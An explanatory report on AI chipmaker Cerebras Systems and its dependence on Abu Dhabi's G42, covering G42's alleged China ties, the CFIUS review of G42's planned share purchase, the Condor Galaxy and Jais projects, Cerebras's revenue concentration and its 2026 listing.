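# G42, Cerebras and the CFIUS review of G42's stake

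## The two companies and the rules on foreign investment

Cerebras Systems, an AI chip maker in Sunnyvale, California, grew on orders from its main customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, which also owned some of its shares. In 2024 G42 committed to buy another $335 million of shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, reviewed the purchase, and Cerebras's stock market listing stalled during the review. Cerebras says the review ended in March 2025. It withdrew its listing in October 2025 and went public in May 2026. The objections officials could raise to the purchase depended on who the two companies were and what the law allowed the committee to review.

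### Cerebras and the wafer-scale chip

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, founded the company in 2015 with Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, Sean Lie and Jean-Philippe Fricker. The five had worked together at SeaMicro, a server company that Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 and sold to the chipmaker AMD in 2012 for $334 million.

Cerebras makes each of its processors from almost an entire wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. The version it introduced in March 2024 measures 215 millimetres on each side and holds 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 processing cores.

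Most AI developers use GPUs (graphics processing units), the much smaller chips on which Nvidia built its business. A large AI model needs more memory and computing power than one GPU has, so engineers have to work out how to split it among hundreds or thousands of them. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results through cables and switches, which takes time and electricity. On a wafer-scale chip, the cores exchange data across the silicon itself, and fast memory sits next to them. In June 2022, Cerebras trained models of up to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on one machine.

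The design has drawbacks. A single machine draws about 25 kilowatts and can cost $3 million. Every wafer has flaws, and Cerebras cannot discard the bad pieces, so it has to route the computation around them. The company spent about $200 million and took until July 2019 to work out how to power and cool so large a chip without cracking it. The largest jobs still require a cluster, though one with fewer and larger parts. In September 2022 Cerebras said it could link up to 192 machines.

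Cerebras's early buyers were mostly drug companies and research laboratories, including GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca and the US national laboratories. In October 2022 Sandia National Laboratories began using a Cerebras machine in work on the American nuclear stockpile, which gave security officials some interest in the company as a supplier. Cerebras was still small, with revenue of $24.6 million in 2022, although investors had valued it at more than $4 billion a year earlier in a funding round that Abu Dhabi Growth Fund helped to lead. Abu Dhabi money was therefore in the company before G42 began ordering supercomputers in 2023 and transformed its sales.

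### G42 and its Chinese ties

G42 was founded in 2018 and works in AI, cloud computing, data centres and health care. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chief executive is Peng Xiao. According to Bloomberg (2024), its parent company is Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake also hold stakes. Although G42 is largely a private business on paper, the man who controls it also runs the UAE's security policy, and American officials had little reason to treat those roles as separate.

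Biden administration officials were mainly worried about G42's ties to China. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that they had pressed G42 to cut ties with Chinese companies such as Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Fortune (2023) noted that the sources were officials speaking on background. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) reports that they feared China was using the relationship for espionage and that G42 could give it access to advanced AI technology and to Americans' genetic data from donated COVID tests.

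On January 3, 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Organizations on the list cannot obtain controlled American technology without a licence. In his letter, published six days later (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024), Gallagher named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as American companies with exposure to G42. He did not mention Cerebras, but he named two of its partners. One was Inception, G42's AI unit and one of the 13, which had just developed the Arabic-English language model Jais with Cerebras. The other was the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), later Cerebras's largest customer. Gallagher wanted Commerce to investigate whether G42 was using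 its links with the university for illicit technology transfer.

There was solid evidence of G42's connection to Huawei. Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, and Huawei had until then sold it servers and other data centre equipment. G42 also acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities. The Wire China used company records to identify Xiao as executive director of a Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, an Emirati firm where he had held senior posts. It also reported that Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017. What the Beijing subsidiary did remained unclear.

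The more serious charges had weaker public evidence. Gallagher wrote that Xiao's network of companies materially supported China's fusion of military and civilian technology, and cited documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach. Most of the letter's footnotes cite press reports. Gallagher also described a significant risk of diversion, the charge that mattered most for a seller of AI hardware, but gave no example of an American chip that had been diverted. The committee's web summary, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses a scientist with links to G42 of stealing US military-funded research. The letter makes a weaker claim, that the scientist did such research while enrolled in a Chinese talent programme.

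In October 2025, after the Cerebras review had ended, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had passed to Huawei and was then used to upgrade two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The report, which Middle East Eye summarised, relied on unnamed sources. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have since repeated the claim with the word "reportedly", without confirming it themselves. If the report is right, the agencies that advise CFIUS had this intelligence two years before G42's share purchase reached the committee, and reviewers had more to consider than the public argument about Huawei servers.

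G42 rejected the letter's allegations. In *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* (Cabral, 2024), it said that partnerships with Chinese firms were standard practice among global technology companies, and that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technologies had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese ones. The timing of G42's dealings with Chinese companies fits poorly with that claim. In March 2023, Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report, *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023), that G42 had "in recent months" bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, through its 42XFund, and the Huawei phase-out came after that.

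In early 2024 Xiao said that "all of our China investments that were previously made are already divested" and promised to deepen G42's partnership with Cerebras, in an interview for Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the sale. The sale followed talks with the Commerce Department and a secret agreement G42 had reached with the Biden administration in 2023, before Gallagher wrote. It also cleared the way for a Microsoft investment in G42, which the White House liked because it displaced Huawei, according to Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024).

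In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the 42XFund. Lunate is also part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, so G42 could truthfully say that it had left China while the ByteDance shares stayed under his control. Outsiders can't judge whether this arrangement broke the agreement with Washington, because the terms are secret. But it does explain why some officials, notably at the Pentagon, still doubted the break with China in the year of the Cerebras purchase.

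### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS, the committee that would judge that purchase, began under executive orders, and Congress wrote it into law in 2007 after an outcry over an Emirati company's plan to take over operations at six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). A second law, in 2018, extended its reach from takeovers to certain minority stakes. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The other eight members head the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence attend without a vote.

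A case normally starts when the buyer and the American company file either a declaration, a short form that CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full written notice. If they file a notice, Treasury staff check that it is complete and circulate it to the member agencies. A review of up to 45 days begins on the next business day, and the Director of National Intelligence provides a threat analysis for it. CFIUS can ask follow-up questions at any point, and the parties have three business days to answer each one unless staff allow more time.

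The case moves to an investigation of up to 45 more days if a national security risk remains after the review, a foreign government controls the transaction, or the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. The Treasury can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. More than half of the 209 notices in 2024 went to investigation. If the committee cannot settle a case, it goes to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The President can block a deal only after finding both that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might act to impair national security and that no other law is adequate to deal with the danger.

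Together these limits come to 120 days, but they start over with each new notice, and a deal can go through more than one. The parties may ask to withdraw a notice at any time during the review or investigation, and CFIUS may attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring them to file again later. In 2024, parties withdrew during the investigation in 49 cases, and most of them refiled.

Withdrawing a notice gives the parties more time, often to negotiate mitigation, the committee's term for an agreement or a set of conditions imposed by CFIUS to reduce a risk so that the deal can go ahead. One agency then monitors compliance, and CFIUS can penalize breaches, as it did four times in 2024. It adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices that year, and in seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. Prohibition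 is much rarer. By April 2026, presidents had blocked 11 transactions, four of them in semiconductors and none with a buyer from the Gulf. For a company such as Cerebras, a review was more likely to lead to delay and conditions than to prohibition.

The law forbids CFIUS from disclosing what the parties to a deal file, and the committee will not confirm or deny that it is reviewing a particular deal. The vast majority of public information about the Cerebras case therefore comes from Cerebras, which had to describe the review to prospective shareholders.

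### Control, covered investments and the duty to file

CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of shares in a company only if the purchase falls within its rules, Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules give it jurisdiction over such purchases on two main grounds.

The older route is control. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines this as the power to decide important matters in a business, such as selling major assets, entering or ending significant contracts and appointing senior managers, whether or not the holder uses that power. It can come from votes, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements, so the size of a stake does little on its own to establish control. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7 percent of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts,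 as does an investor with 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not have control.

Since 2020 the rules have also reached covered investments, which are stakes without control in a "TID U.S. business". The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data, and the technology branch takes in companies that design or make critical technologies, including many products under export control. A stake in such a company is a covered investment, under the definition that FindLaw reproduces, if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

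- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to a seat;
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive side of the business, other than by voting shares.

An investor who gets no such access or influence has not made a covered investment, according to the exclusions in CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 800.304*. The amount invested does not matter, so a foreign buyer could put hundreds of millions of dollars into an American chipmaker and stay outside both tests, provided the money brought neither. Under the 2020 rule in the Federal Register, CFIUS can also examine a change in an existing investor's rights, which matters for a shareholder who later seeks a larger stake.

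Most filings are voluntary, but the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file in two cases, at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The first is when a foreign buyer acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID business and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the buyer. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines this as at least 25 percent of the votes in the American company for the buyer, and at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer for the state. The 49 percent threshold is awkward to apply to G42, because its parent is the private firm of a serving state official.

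Under the other exception, filing is compulsory if the American company makes or designs a critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the investor, and the investor is gaining control or making a covered investment. To decide whether authorisation would be needed, the rules treat the investor as the end user, at its principal place of business, and disregard most licence exceptions. A passive stake that gives no control and is not a covered investment does not require a filing, however sensitive the product.

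Companies often file even when filing is voluntary. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen it only in narrow circumstances, a protection known as safe harbour. A deal within its jurisdiction that nobody notified stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the investor to sell years after the deal closes. A company preparing to offer its shares to the public would have to disclose that possibility in its prospectus as a risk to new shareholders.

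## What G42 bought: Condor Galaxy, Jais and most of Cerebras's output

G42 was already buying most of Cerebras's output when it committed in 2024 to buy more shares in the company. Its orders began in 2023 with a set of supercomputers, and they gave it leverage over Cerebras beyond what its shareholding provided.

### Condor Galaxy

In July 2023 G42 and Cerebras announced Condor Galaxy, a network of nine AI supercomputers that would together reach 36 exaflops, or 36 billion billion calculations per second. That figure is a theoretical peak for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. It is not comparable with the figures in rankings of scientific supercomputers, which measure performance on slower, more precise arithmetic.

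The first machine linked 64 of Cerebras's CS-2 systems, each built around one wafer-scale chip, and cost G42 about $100 million. Half the systems were running when the companies announced it. They planned to put the next two machines in Austin, Texas, and Asheville, North Carolina, but later chose other sites.

| Machine | Announced | Site | Systems | Stated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Galaxy 1 | July 2023 | Santa Clara, California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaflops |
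| Condor Galaxy 2 | November 2023 | Stockton, California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaflops |
| Condor Galaxy 3 | March 2024 | Dallas, Texas | 64 CS-3 | 8 exaflops |

The third machine is twice as powerful because it uses the newer CS-3. Cerebras rated each CS-3 at 125 petaflops, an eighth of an exaflop, and said its new chip doubled the performance of the old one for the same price.

These three machines gave the network 16 of its planned 36 exaflops. Cerebras's revenue suggests that G42 had paid for about four of the nine planned machines by the end of 2025, unless the price fell sharply. Cerebras recorded about $312 million in revenue from G42 in 2023 and 2024 combined, enough for three machines at the original price, and about $122 million more in 2025.

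G42 owned the machines and Cerebras operated them, all in the United States. G42 did not need all of their capacity, and the companies offered the rest to outside customers as a cloud service. Cerebras's *Prospectus Summary*, from its first attempt to go public in 2024, lists the "Condor Galaxy Cloud", owned by G42, beside Cerebras's own cloud as a way to buy its computing. The arrangement suited a young hardware company because G42 paid for the machines, and Cerebras could still use them to win over developers who would never buy a $3 million system.

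Cerebras later also used the sites for inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model. In 2023 it had sold the machines mainly for training AI models, but in August 2024 it started a cloud inference service. By March 2025 it listed Santa Clara, Stockton and Dallas, which it ran jointly with G42, among the service's data centres.

In June 2026 Cerebras said it was short of capacity and would spend the rest of the year "temporarily renting" its own systems back from "an existing customer", according to Glancy Law, a firm that represents shareholders in lawsuits. Cerebras did not name the customer, but G42 and MBZUAI are the obvious candidates because they had bought most of the hardware it had sold. Quartz (2026) reported that the rent would reduce Cerebras's margin on cloud services by 10 to 15 percentage points. If the customer is G42, Cerebras now depends on one of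 its largest buyers for computing capacity.

### Jais

The best-known product of the first machine is the Arabic-English model Jais. G42's Inception unit, MBZUAI and Cerebras released the first version in August 2023.

The main problem in training Jais was a shortage of Arabic text. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, but the web holds far less usable Arabic than English. A common rule of thumb at the time called for about 20 tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) for every parameter in a model. Jais had 13 billion parameters, so by this rule it needed roughly 260 billion tokens. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sengupta et al., 2023) reports that the team gathered about 55 billion in Arabic.

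To stretch this supply, the developers machine-translated English text, mostly from Wikipedia and books, which added about 18 billion tokens. They then ran the model over the Arabic collection about 1.6 times, for a total of 116 billion tokens. They also included 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code, so Arabic made up only 29 percent of the 395 billion tokens in the training run. The developers hoped that general knowledge and reasoning learned from English would carry over into Arabic.

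The final training run used 16 CS-2 systems, a quarter of Condor Galaxy 1. The team then trained a chat version on about 10 million examples of instructions and answers in the two languages. Sengupta and colleagues reported that the models beat every open Arabic or multilingual rival in Arabic by a sizable margin, and were competitive in English with open models of similar size trained on much more English. The approach seems to have worked, though the developers ran these tests themselves, and many of the Arabic questions were translated from English, which makes them a poor test of how well a model handles Arab history or everyday speech.

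A version with 30 billion parameters followed in November 2023. In August 2024 the partners released 20 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They made the largest of these by training Llama 2, an English-centred model from Meta, further on Arabic. They returned to training from scratch for Jais 2, released in December 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

With Jais, G42 could offer Arab governments and companies a model built for Arabic. MBZUAI, which had opened only a few years earlier, got a research result that people outside the Gulf noticed. Cerebras got a public demonstration that its machines could train a model from start to finish, which few customers had tried at this scale. But I don't think Jais was a commercial reason for the orders that followed, because training it took only a quarter of one machine.

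### The 2024 order

In 2024 G42 committed to buy $1.43 billion of products and services from Cerebras, about 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. G42 agreed to pay part of this in advance and received a volume discount. The agreement also tied some of G42's rights to buy Cerebras shares to the size of its orders.

G42 accounted for $119.1 million of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, including 97 percent of all hardware revenue, according to *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells, was 41.1 percent, down from 50.5 percent a year earlier. Sacra attributes the fall to the discounts for G42. The earlier margin is based on only $8.7 million of revenue, so the drop is a poor guide to how large those discounts were. Gross profit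 rose from about $4 million to about $56 million.

The advance payments mattered more than the margin. Cerebras lost $66.6 million in that half-year, yet its operations brought in $311.8 million of cash, more than twice its revenue of $136.4 million. Non-cash costs, such as depreciation and shares granted to staff, are too small to explain the gap. They came to about $13 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Most of the cash must have come from customers who paid for machines before Cerebras delivered them. The totals are not broken down by customer, but G42 very probably supplied most of this money because it had the large prepaid order.

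Advance payments run down as the seller delivers. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras's balance of advance payments fell by $159.6 million, and its operations used $54.9 million of cash. Cerebras therefore needed either another large prepayment or new investors.

G42's later purchases were small compared with its $1.43 billion commitment. From July 2024 to March 2026, Cerebras recorded about $271 million of revenue from G42, less than a fifth of that amount. If MBZUAI took over part of the order, and its purchases from the start of 2025 count towards it, the total is about $709 million, or about half the commitment.

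### Two customers in Abu Dhabi

The table shows how much of Cerebras's revenue came from its two Abu Dhabi customers, G42 and MBZUAI. The dollar amounts for each customer are approximate and calculated from the percentages. A dash means there is no separate figure for MBZUAI, and any purchases it made in those periods are included under other customers.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Other customers |
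|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7m | 83% ($65m) | – | 17% ($13m) |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4m | 87% ($119m) | – | 13% ($17m) |
| All of 2024 | $290.3m | 85% ($247m) | – | 15% ($44m) |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5m | 64% ($64m) | 24% ($24m) | 12% ($12m) |
| All of 2025 | $510.0m | 24% ($122m) | 62% ($316m) | 14% ($71m) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4m | 11% ($21m) | 63% ($122m) | 26% ($50m) |

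G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but MBZUAI took its place, with 62 percent according to 7wData, a technology news site. Together the two accounted for about 86 percent of revenue in 2025, almost exactly G42's share the year before. In dollars, that was an increase from about $247 million from G42 alone to $439 million from both.

Nearly all of the change came after March 2025, when Cerebras says the CFIUS review ended. In the first quarter, G42 was still a much larger customer than MBZUAI. Over the remaining nine months, MBZUAI accounted for about $292 million of revenue and G42 for about $59 million. The revenue figures do not show why, and the timing may be a coincidence.

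Whether G42 and MBZUAI count as two customers depends on how closely they are linked. Cerebras states that they "are considered related parties with respect to each other" under the American accounting standard. The standard covers organizations under common control as well as those where one can significantly influence how the other is run, so the label alone leaves unclear which applies. Cerebras defines "G42" as the company and its affiliates but lists MBZUAI separately, so it evidently does not regard the university as part of the group. The distinction matters little to an investor, because a political dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi would threaten both sets of orders at once.

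The breakdown of revenue by region is even less useful for tracing sales to Abu Dhabi, because Cerebras assigns each sale to the place where it bills the customer. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported $74.9 million from the United States and $24.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although G42 alone had bought about $64 million. At least $39 million of G42's purchases must therefore appear as American revenue. A year later, with MBZUAI as the main buyer, revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose to $123.2 million, which makes the Gulf look like a new market even though Cerebras was already selling to Abu Dhabi.

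### Lifeline or liability

Cerebras would probably not have become a large company without G42. In 2022 it lost $177.7 million, about seven times its revenue. In a letter in the company's final prospectus, Cerebras (2026), its founders admit that in this period "our solutions struggled to find a home". G42 then ordered machines by the dozen and paid for many of them early. Those orders gave Cerebras the means to manufacture in volume. They also gave it experience in building and running large clusters, and later customers would want to see that experience before they signed.

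In their letter, the founders credit the success of ChatGPT and the demand for fast answers that followed, and name OpenAI and Amazon as the leaders who chose them. They don't mention G42 or MBZUAI, which together had supplied most of Cerebras's revenue for three years. That demand did bring in OpenAI, but Cerebras needed the revenue from G42 and MBZUAI to keep going until then.

There is also a strong case that this revenue was fragile, and the best evidence is how little Cerebras sold to anyone else. Its other customers bought about $13 million in 2023, roughly half of what the whole company had sold the year before. Total revenue grew 220 percent that year, but the business outside Abu Dhabi shrank. In the *Risk Factors* section of its 2024 prospectus, Cerebras warned that G42 might need less computing, buy it from competitors, or become unable to buy for reasons outside its control. A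 change in American rules on the UAE could have suddenly prevented G42 from buying.

I think both cases are right, but at different dates. In 2023 Cerebras had little to lose by depending on G42, since otherwise it would probably have remained a small supplier to laboratories and drug companies. By late 2024 it was asking the public to buy its shares, and new shareholders would have taken on the dependence without having benefited from G42's earlier support. Sales to other customers recovered to about $44 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025, but at that pace they would have taken many years to match sales to Abu Dhabi.

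### OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft

In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, delivered in stages from 2026 to 2028 (data-centre capacity is measured by the electricity it draws). The deal is worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI may add another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

OpenAI's terms resemble G42's. OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion at the start, which Cerebras can repay in computing services instead of cash, and received rights to buy Cerebras shares. Other terms show that OpenAI had more bargaining power. Cerebras may not sell certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI can end all or part of the agreement if capacity arrives late. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately.

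The OpenAI contract has so far produced little revenue relative to its size. OpenAI accounted for $16.9 million of Cerebras's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about 9 percent, while G42 and MBZUAI still accounted for 74 percent. At the end of March, Cerebras had $25 billion of contracted work to deliver, much of it for OpenAI, and expected to record only $4 billion of that, or 16 percent, as revenue within two years.

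The agreements with other large technology companies are smaller or less definite. Amazon signed in June 2026 to lease Cerebras systems for several years and run them in its own data centres. It has options to buy more, and Cerebras has guaranteed it a minimum amount of manufacturing capacity, which could sit idle if Amazon does not use those options. Microsoft became a customer in the autumn. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company gave few details and that Feldman expected the first revenue in early 2027. Cerebras's contracted work had risen only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion, even with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft among its customers, which did little to ease worries that the new deals are small.

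Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cloud and other services, which include OpenAI's contract, accounted for $141.9 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Hardware sales, which G42's orders had dominated in 2024, fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. This suggests that Abu Dhabi's share of revenue is shrinking, though hardware sales are an imperfect measure of it. In the first quarter, G42 and MBZUAI together spent about $143 million, more than Cerebras's entire hardware revenue of $110.6 million, so they must also have been buying cloud services.

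## The share purchase, the review and the delayed listing

G42 owned only about 1 percent of Cerebras, despite its many orders. The agreement it signed in May 2024 would have raised that to about 15 percent and allowed it to buy more as its orders grew.

### What G42 held and what it agreed to buy

G42 paid $40 million for its 1 percent stake in Cerebras in 2021, according to Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO*. That price implies a valuation of about $4 billion, which matches the funding round Cerebras held that autumn. Cerebras sold shares in that round at $27.74 each, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus submitted confidentially in June 2024. At that price, $40 million buys about 1.44 million shares.

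In May 2024 a fund affiliated with G42 agreed to buy another 22,851,296 Cerebras shares for $335 million, or $14.66 each, in what Cerebras calls the G42 Primary Purchase. The shares were preferred stock, which converts one for one into common stock when Cerebras lists. The purchase needed regulatory approval, and either side could end the agreement if the sale had not closed by April 15, 2025. Cerebras had about 136 million shares outstanding at the end of 2024, so the purchase would have given G42 about 14 percent of the enlarged total, excluding employees' options.

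The price of $14.66 a share was 47 percent below what investors had paid in 2021, but it does not appear to have been a gift to Cerebras's largest customer. In its accounts, Cerebras valued the commitment at zero when G42 made it, so it evidently regarded the price as close to fair at the time. The price became a bargain only later, as Cerebras's value rose. Other investors bought $85 million of shares in the same round on the same terms.

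The agreement also included the G42 Option, which let G42 buy more shares if it ordered enough from Cerebras. If G42 placed a single order of more than $500 million, and its orders totaled less than $5 billion, it could spend up to 10 percent of their value on shares at a 17.5 percent discount. The discount applied to the price in Cerebras's latest arm's-length sale of preferred stock or, after a listing, to the average closing price over 30 days. An order of $1 billion would have let G42 buy shares worth about $121 million for $100 million, a rebate of about 2 percent on the order. With orders close to $5 billion, G42 could have spent almost $500 million on shares, more than the Primary Purchase. The option also needed regulatory approval and was due to expire at the end of 2025.

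If CFIUS blocked the purchase, the companies would seek an equivalent "economic solution", meaning that G42 would get something of similar financial value in another form. The phrase doesn't specify the form or the amount, but the fallback suggests that the companies saw a refusal as a real possibility and regarded the shares as part of what G42 was getting for its orders.

### From voting to non-voting shares

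In July 2024 Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice asking CFIUS to approve the Primary Purchase. At that point G42 would have received voting shares. Both the June draft prospectus and the third draft, which Cerebras (2024) submitted on August 29, offered a single class of common stock with one vote per share.

The September version offered "Class A" stock instead, because Cerebras had added a non-voting Class N for G42. That month the companies also rewrote the purchase agreement to give G42 a new series of preferred stock, identical to the old one but without votes. They made these changes about two months after filing the notice, which suggests they were responding to the committee.

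The change would have cost G42 little money. Class N shares have no vote, but they carry the same rights to dividends and sale proceeds as Class A shares, and each normally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an outsider.

The companies then argued that an investment without voting rights did not need a CFIUS review, and asked to withdraw the notice, according to the technology site TensorFeed. The committee was still considering that request when Cerebras published its prospectus in September.

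The argument is weaker than it sounds because giving up votes mainly addresses control, which a holder of 15 percent with no special rights would probably not have had anyway. Giving up votes does not remove the rights that make a smaller stake a covered investment, such as a board seat or access to private technical information.

The companies needed to show that G42's investment gave it none of those rights. They had a good case on board seats, since the June draft lists directors from four American investment firms and none from G42. Access to technical information is harder to judge, because G42 was also a customer that had developed AI models with Cerebras. Outsiders can't easily separate what it learned as a customer from what it would have learned as an investor.

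The terms that ended the review also suggest that removing the votes was not enough. In the first quarter of 2025, after discussions with CFIUS, the companies agreed in principle to take G42 out of the share agreement it had signed alongside other investors. If G42 went ahead, it would buy non-voting stock under a separate contract. They also agreed to remove the prices and volume commitments from a commercial agreement they had signed in May 2024. Cerebras says CFIUS granted the withdrawal on March 27, 2025, based on those representations.

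If the committee had accepted the companies' argument, it would have had little reason to wait six months or to care about the terms of a supply contract. It seems more likely that officials were worried about G42's influence as a customer, which the shares would have reinforced. This is an inference, because the committee has published no reasons.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. By Cerebras's account, the notice concerned the 2024 share purchase and was withdrawn. Unlike an approval, a withdrawal brings no safe harbour. CW Pakistan instead describes Cerebras as clearing a review of G42's 2021 investment and its purchase commitments.

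### Nineteen months to a listing

In October 2024 Cerebras called off its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. A company does not need permission from CFIUS to list, but Cerebras could not tell investors whether G42, its main customer, would pay it $335 million or own a seventh of the company. Its accounts carried no deferred listing costs at the end of 2024, which suggests that it had already written off the costs of its first attempt to list.

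The review then ran well past the 105-day limit for a single notice. In March 2025 a press report blamed the delay on unfilled posts in the new Trump administration. Those vacancies may well have slowed the final weeks, but the companies had filed about six months before President Trump took office on January 20, 2025.

Cerebras went public more than 13 months after CFIUS granted the withdrawal. Before that, in September and October 2025, it sold private investors $1.1 billion of preferred stock at $36.23 a share, including $700 million to funds managed by Fidelity. The round valued the company at $8.1 billion, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). In October, Cerebras withdrew its planned listing. Feldman said the prospectus was out of date and the company wanted to file again with current results and an updated account of its strategy.

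Feldman's explanation fits the record better than Semafor's report that Cerebras pulled the prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators". The review of the share purchase had ended six months before the withdrawal. The prospectus had financial results only up to June 2024 and described a G42 investment that was no longer going to happen. Cerebras had filed no update in 2025.

Cerebras needed a new prospectus because the old one was stale, but that doesn't explain why it waited to list. The private round was probably a large part of the reason, since it raised more than three times what G42 had promised and removed the immediate need to raise money through a listing. Cerebras also had a reason to wait until it had customers outside Abu Dhabi. It signed its contract with OpenAI in December 2025 and filed publicly for a new listing in April 2026.

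Cerebras first proposed to sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125 in its IPO, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026). On May 11 it raised the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, and two days later it set the price at $185. The sale raised $5.55 billion. Nolan and Goldman (2026) reported that the shares rose to more than double the offer price on May 14, the first day of trading.

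The review therefore accounts for roughly the first six of the 19 months between the cancelled roadshow and the listing. It may have had some effect after that, because the companies still had to unwind their agreements, but Cerebras could have returned to the market much sooner than it did.

### The purchase lapses

G42 never bought the 22.85 million shares. After CFIUS granted the withdrawal, the companies had 19 days to sign a new contract and close the sale before either could walk away, but they did not sign one. In August 2025 Cerebras and its investors restated the original agreement without G42, which also ended the G42 Option. Cerebras says it and G42 also terminated the entire commercial agreement of May 2024. That agreement's date and volume commitments suggest it was the contract behind the $1.43 billion order. If so, its termination would help explain why G42 later bought so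 much less.

It is odd that G42 let the purchase go, because Cerebras valued its preferred stock at $30.56 a share at the end of 2024, more than twice the $14.66 G42 had agreed to pay. Cerebras has not explained why the sale failed. It had a good reason not to rush, because it could sell any shares G42 did not buy to someone else for much more.

The lapsed purchase also produced the largest items in Cerebras's results for 2024 and 2025. Cerebras had promised to sell shares to G42 at $14.66 each, and accounting rules required it to record a liability when their value rose above that price. At the end of 2024 the shares were valued at $30.56, a difference of $15.90 a share. Multiplied by G42's 22,851,296 shares, that comes to $363.3 million, which matches the liability on the balance sheet.

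Cerebras recorded a loss of $401.3 million in 2024 on its commitments to sell shares. Most of the loss came from the commitment to G42, and the other $37.9 million came from a commitment to a different investor, which bought its shares that September. When G42's purchase lapsed in 2025, Cerebras removed the liability and recorded a gain of $363.3 million. Neither the loss nor the gain involved cash.

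These entries make the company's progress hard to judge. Cerebras reported a net loss of $481.6 million for 2024 and a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but the profit resulted from the end of the G42 deal. Without the share commitments, its loss would have grown from about $80 million in 2024 to $126 million in 2025.

The lapse cost G42 more each time Cerebras sold shares. The 2024 and 2026 prospectuses both list another investor's 3,069,577 shares from the same round at the same price, so Cerebras did not split its stock in between and the numbers are comparable over time.

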